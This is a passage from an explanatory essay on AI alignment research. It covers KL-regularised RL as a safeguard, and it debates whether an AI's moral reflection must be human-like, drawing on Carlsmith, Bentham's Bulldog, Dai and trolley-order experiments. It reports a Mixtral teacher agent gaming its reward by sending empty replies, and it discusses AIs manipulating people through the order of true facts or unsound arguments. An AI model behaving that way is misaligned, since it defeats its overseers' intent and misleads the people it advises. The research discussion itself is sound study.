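Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover today's leading assistants, because post-training also uses reinforcement learning (RL). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether keeping the model close to its base model is a good enough safeguard.

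Suppose the base model imitates people and is used in a situation unlike any in its data. Its data don't rule out that a person would follow some simple but strange strategy there, so it gives that strategy a probability of one in a thousand. A model that always follows the strategy has a divergence from the base model of only log 1,000, or about 6.9. Most of this divergence comes from the first few steps, because once the pattern is clear, the base model predicts that it will continue.

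Cohen and colleagues prove, for an idealised predictor, that a model can get nearly the highest possible reward while its divergence, measured this way, stays small, even if the people it imitates would never behave like that. It only has to wait for a new kind of event that is simple to describe. More training data hardly helps, because such events keep occurring. Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, even with a perfect copy of Alice as the base model. Training would then shift the full 0.1 of probability that the limit allows onto the acts with the highest reward, whereas a pure imitator has no incentive to favour those acts.

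They tested this with the open model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. Its total divergence from the base model was capped at 20 for the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. Much of the allowed divergence was used on the first few empty messages. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it judged the base model to be the better teacher 88.7% of the time. The experiment shows training amplifying a simple behaviour that few real teachers would display, though that behaviour wasn't catastrophic and the experiment doesn't test every step of the proof.

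Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the imitator that asks for help. This would rule out anything Alice would never do, as long as the correct model remained among the leading ones. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for large neural networks. Several separately trained networks might approximate it. Where a catastrophe is possible, however, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

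Cohen and Hutter think imitators don't pose the extinction risk that they see in systems that use reinforcement learning to plan over the long term, and they suggest that regulators treat the two differently. A base model is the closest existing system to the imitator they have in mind. But recent training text includes a lot of writing by AI assistants, so even a base model no longer imitates only people.

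## Whether an AI's reflection needs to be human-like

A system that reasons better than people might not need to imitate them. An AI that calculates how much weight a bridge can bear, for example, should not repeat engineers' typical mistakes. But it is harder to say what better reasoning means for questions such as whether a town should build a stadium or what counts as taking advantage of someone. For these questions, it might matter whether even a very capable system reflects as people do.

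### Extending a concept to new cases

Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that an AI's reflection sometimes needs to be human-like. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He compares philosophy to the way a machine-learning system handles a distribution shift. People learn a concept such as cruelty from familiar cases, which are like training data, and then meet cases where they aren't sure how it applies. Philosophers look for a principle that fits the familiar cases and check what it implies for the strange ones. If they dislike the result, they change either the principle or their judgement of the case, and repeat this until their principles and judgements fit together. They call this end point *reflective equilibrium*.

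The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs will have to apply human concepts to cases unlike any that people are used to.
2. For some concepts, no way of extending them to such cases is objectively correct.
3. People still care which way an AI chooses.
4. An AI should therefore extend these concepts in a way that people would endorse.

Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Most people have views about cruelty, illness and animals, but different ways of refining those views lead to different answers, and perhaps none of them is correct. Someone may still want an AI to use their way of refining views, just because it is theirs. They probably couldn't describe it well enough to write instructions, and a very intelligent system without a human background might never arrive at it, so Carlsmith compares the teaching to bringing someone up in a culture.

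The conclusion concerns what people would endorse, which differs from how they actually reason. Alice sometimes gets tired and loses track of an argument, but she wouldn't want an AI to do so when reflecting on her behalf. An AI could therefore satisfy Carlsmith's condition and still do badly on most tests of imitation. If it had learned all her habits of thought but not which ones she would want to keep, it could also pass those tests without satisfying the condition.

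### When the AI can't ask

An AI that is unsure how to extend a concept can often ask people. Carlsmith's main example of a concept where asking may not work is manipulation. Suppose an AI advises Alice on the stadium and can predict that she will support it if she hears about the jobs first, and oppose it if she hears about the cost first. The AI's statements are true in either order. Brainwashing is obviously manipulation, but people have no settled view on whether choosing the order of true statements counts, perhaps because human advisers can rarely predict the effect. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to face such choices constantly, because they will predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers.

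Asking Alice which order she prefers doesn't help if her answer also depends on how the AI puts the question. In other cases there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated to explain to her, and the AI then has to extend the concept of manipulation without her. Carlsmith thinks that if AIs systematically manipulated people, it would be a catastrophe on the scale of losing humanity's future.

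The AI could use an accurate simulation of Alice well, to learn which kinds of persuasion she would accept as fair, or badly, to learn which order of facts would win her vote. Carlsmith expects superintelligent AIs to know how people would extend their concepts, and so thinks the main difficulty is getting the AIs to reason that way themselves. Current models may also lack the knowledge, since they were poor at predicting how opinions changed in deliberative polls.

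### How much likeness is enough

Carlsmith doesn't claim that AIs have to reflect exactly as people do. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Borderline cases also tend to matter less than clear ones. For example, someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive. And people often get philosophical questions wrong, usually without lasting damage.

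A slightly different way of reflecting may also be good enough. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that largely overlaps with honesty, and refines it by "schmilosophy". Such an AI could still be honest wherever honesty matters. The overlap has to be closer if the AI tries to be as honest as possible, because maximising anything tends to produce strange cases where the two concepts differ. Indirect normativity would also need a much closer overlap, because it makes a person's simulated conclusions the AI's only goal.

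These limits suggest doing the easier work first. Developers could build AIs that reliably follow instructions, then use them to work out how to make later AIs reflect as people would. Carlsmith worries that developers can't leave the problem of manipulation until then, because the AIs helping with the research could already manipulate the researchers.

### If philosophical questions have answers

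The second premise is the easiest to dispute. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that it is possible for AIs to find the correct answers to major moral questions. If they can, it doesn't matter whether they reason as people do.

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, points out that people already know many things they can't check, such as that stars beyond the visible universe still exist and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet they have worked out that some philosophical theories are false. Developers who aim more directly at philosophical ability should be able to do better than evolution did.

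Perhaps people have moral knowledge only because morality depends on their own attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain what they know about other philosophical subjects, such as time. If morality does depend on people's attitudes, AIs should find moral knowledge easier to acquire, because one can verify what people would care about in other circumstances. This seems too optimistic, since there are no records of what people conclude after reflecting as long as they want, and different circumstances might lead them to different conclusions.

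Philosophers could train such AIs by grading them on how well they reason, whatever they conclude. Recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it, so the AIs might become better philosophers than their graders. They could then grade the next AIs, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this might never settle some disputes. An ideal follower of Kant, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, might reason as well as an ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by the well-being they produce.

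Bentham's Bulldog finds a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One constitution might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general theories. The developers would test the AIs on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and then ask the best performer the philosophical questions that they can't check.

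Suppose the AI that prefers simple theories gets 90% of the checkable questions right and the one that trusts intuitions gets 80%. This is a good reason to prefer simple theories in physics, but a much weaker reason to think that what matters morally is simple. Two AIs that follow the same constitution but start from different moral intuitions could also get the same checkable questions right, so the test can't distinguish between them. In the same way, the sentencing model's perfect record on minor offences didn't show how well it would judge serious ones.

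Bentham's Bulldog recognises that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. But superintelligent AIs might lack some biases that distort people's intuitions, such as failing to grasp very large numbers. Developers could also combine the views of the AIs with the best track records, and trust the answers that quite different methods agree on. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the AIs had learned their intuitions from the same human texts.

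In an interview for Forethought, Adelstein leans towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good instead of what humans would want on reflection, but expects the two to end up the same. If they do, Carlsmith and Adelstein disagree about much less than it seems. Otherwise, an AI that follows Adelstein's instruction might do something that people would reject however long they thought about it, and people would have no independent way to check whether the AI was right.

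### AIs that fall behind in philosophy

Carlsmith and Adelstein both rely on AIs becoming good philosophers, but Dai doubts that this will happen in time. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image models of the time did badly even when the rest of the picture was excellent, because too few of their training pictures showed hands clearly. Anyone can see when a hand has six fingers, so developers could find the mistakes and collect better pictures, and later models drew hands much better. Good examples of philosophy are also scarce, but people can't easily tell when an AI gets it wrong, and nobody has a good account of how to do it well.

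*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents an opposing view from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through small contributions by many people. If he is right, AIs that can automate the sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. A reply notes that logic and set theory describe mathematical reasoning formally, if imperfectly, while philosophy has no comparable description of its own reasoning.

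Replying to Carlsmith, Dai asks what happens if AIs become better than people in most fields but lag behind or go wrong in philosophy. By then it would probably be too late to pause AI development, unless the AIs themselves realised how bad they were at philosophy and why it mattered. Having people grade the AIs' philosophy wouldn't be safe, because a very capable system could find unsound arguments that convince people. Dai would rather pause development earlier and use the time to study, among other things, how philosophy makes progress.

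A reader objected that people would notice the problem and refuse to hand over power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai answered that things could go wrong without a deliberate handover. For example, people might use new technology to lock in their current religious or political values, or AIs trained to persuade might win them over with bad arguments. The comparison with mathematics also seems too favourable, because a mathematician can check a proof line by line, while a bad philosophical argument may look fine to everyone who reads it.

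### People who reflect differently

If AIs should reflect in ways that people would endorse, developers have to decide which people. Suppose Bob and Carla both eat meat and believe it is wrong to cause needless pain. When they notice the conflict, Bob trusts the principle and gives up meat. Carla trusts her judgement that eating meat is fine, and decides that the principle covers only people. Both have reached a reflective equilibrium. A model of either person should reproduce that person's conclusion, but an AI that has to set one policy for animal experiments can't follow both.

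Carlsmith treats the question of whose way of doing philosophy an AI should follow as another form of the familiar question of whose values it should serve, and leaves it open. Dai thinks the problem is more serious, because people disagree so much that many of their ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. As things stand, developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, have AIs reproduce the whole range of traditions, or settle on some compromise, and Dai considers none of these acceptable. Even reflective equilibrium is disputed, and another reader warned Carlsmith against building it into the definition of human-like philosophy.

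### When the order decides the conclusion

A single person's conclusions may also depend on which considerations they encounter first. In experiments on this, people judged hypothetical cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that people were more likely to judge the two cases alike if they saw Footbridge first, mainly because their judgement of Switch changed. Professional philosophers were affected as much as other people.

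The order also influenced whether the philosophers later accepted the Doctrine of Double Effect, which says that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. But the order had no such effect on their support for a principle separating actions from omissions, so the evidence about principles is less consistent.

In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. They told half of the participants to think about variants of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The effect of order was no smaller in this group, or among people who said they were experts or already had a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that such judgements may be too unstable to support philosophical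 theories. But 15 seconds is very little time for reflection, and someone who thought about the cases for a year might well forget which one came first.

The effect could last if early judgements shape the principles that a person later relies on. Suppose Alice sees Switch first. She decides to divert the boxcar, because five deaths are worse than one. Pushing the man still seems wrong to her, and the Doctrine of Double Effect explains the difference, since his body is the means of stopping the boxcar. If she sees Footbridge first, she concludes that nobody may kill one person to save five. She applies this rule to Switch as well, and when she later reads about the doctrine, she sees no difference for it to explain. These are her views once she has considered everything:

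| | Switch first | Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | Wrong | Wrong |
| Diverting the boxcar | Right | Wrong |
| Killing one person to save five | Sometimes right | Never right |
| Doctrine of Double Effect | Accepts it | Rejects it |

Each column is stable because the last three judgements support one another. If a clever argument makes Alice doubt one of them, the other two give her a reason to return to it. An argument would have to undermine at least two at once to move her from one column to the other.

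The difference would matter to an AI that runs a town's flood barriers for Alice and can't reach her. It can divert the water away from five people, but this will drown one person elsewhere. Alice would approve of diverting the water if she had seen Switch first and object if she had seen Footbridge first.

People aren't perfectly predictable, so suppose Alice ends up approving of such acts 80% of the time after seeing Switch first and 40% of the time after seeing Footbridge first. A faithful simulation should give these same probabilities when it knows the order. If it doesn't know the order and both are equally likely, it should give

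P(approves) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

A model that gave 60% whatever the order would be right on average, but it would miss how Alice reaches her view. Its expected log loss would be 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the faithful simulation. A model that reasoned its way to one answer and always gave it wouldn't be simulating Alice, even if it were better at philosophy than she is.

The 60% doesn't settle what the AI should do with the barriers. In Christiano's version of indirect normativity, the AI's probabilities express its uncertainty about a single conclusion Alice would reach. Here she could reach either of two conclusions, depending partly on an accident that she would probably consider irrelevant. The AI could tell her this in advance and ask her to think again. She might then rely only on judgements she reaches in both orders, but this would rule out pushing the man and leave the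 barriers undecided.

The AI would also have to present the two cases to her in some order. If it can predict how the order will affect her conclusion, choosing the order means influencing that conclusion, which is the kind of choice that worries Carlsmith. Picking the order at random would prevent the AI from steering her towards the view it prefers, but her conclusion would then partly depend on chance.
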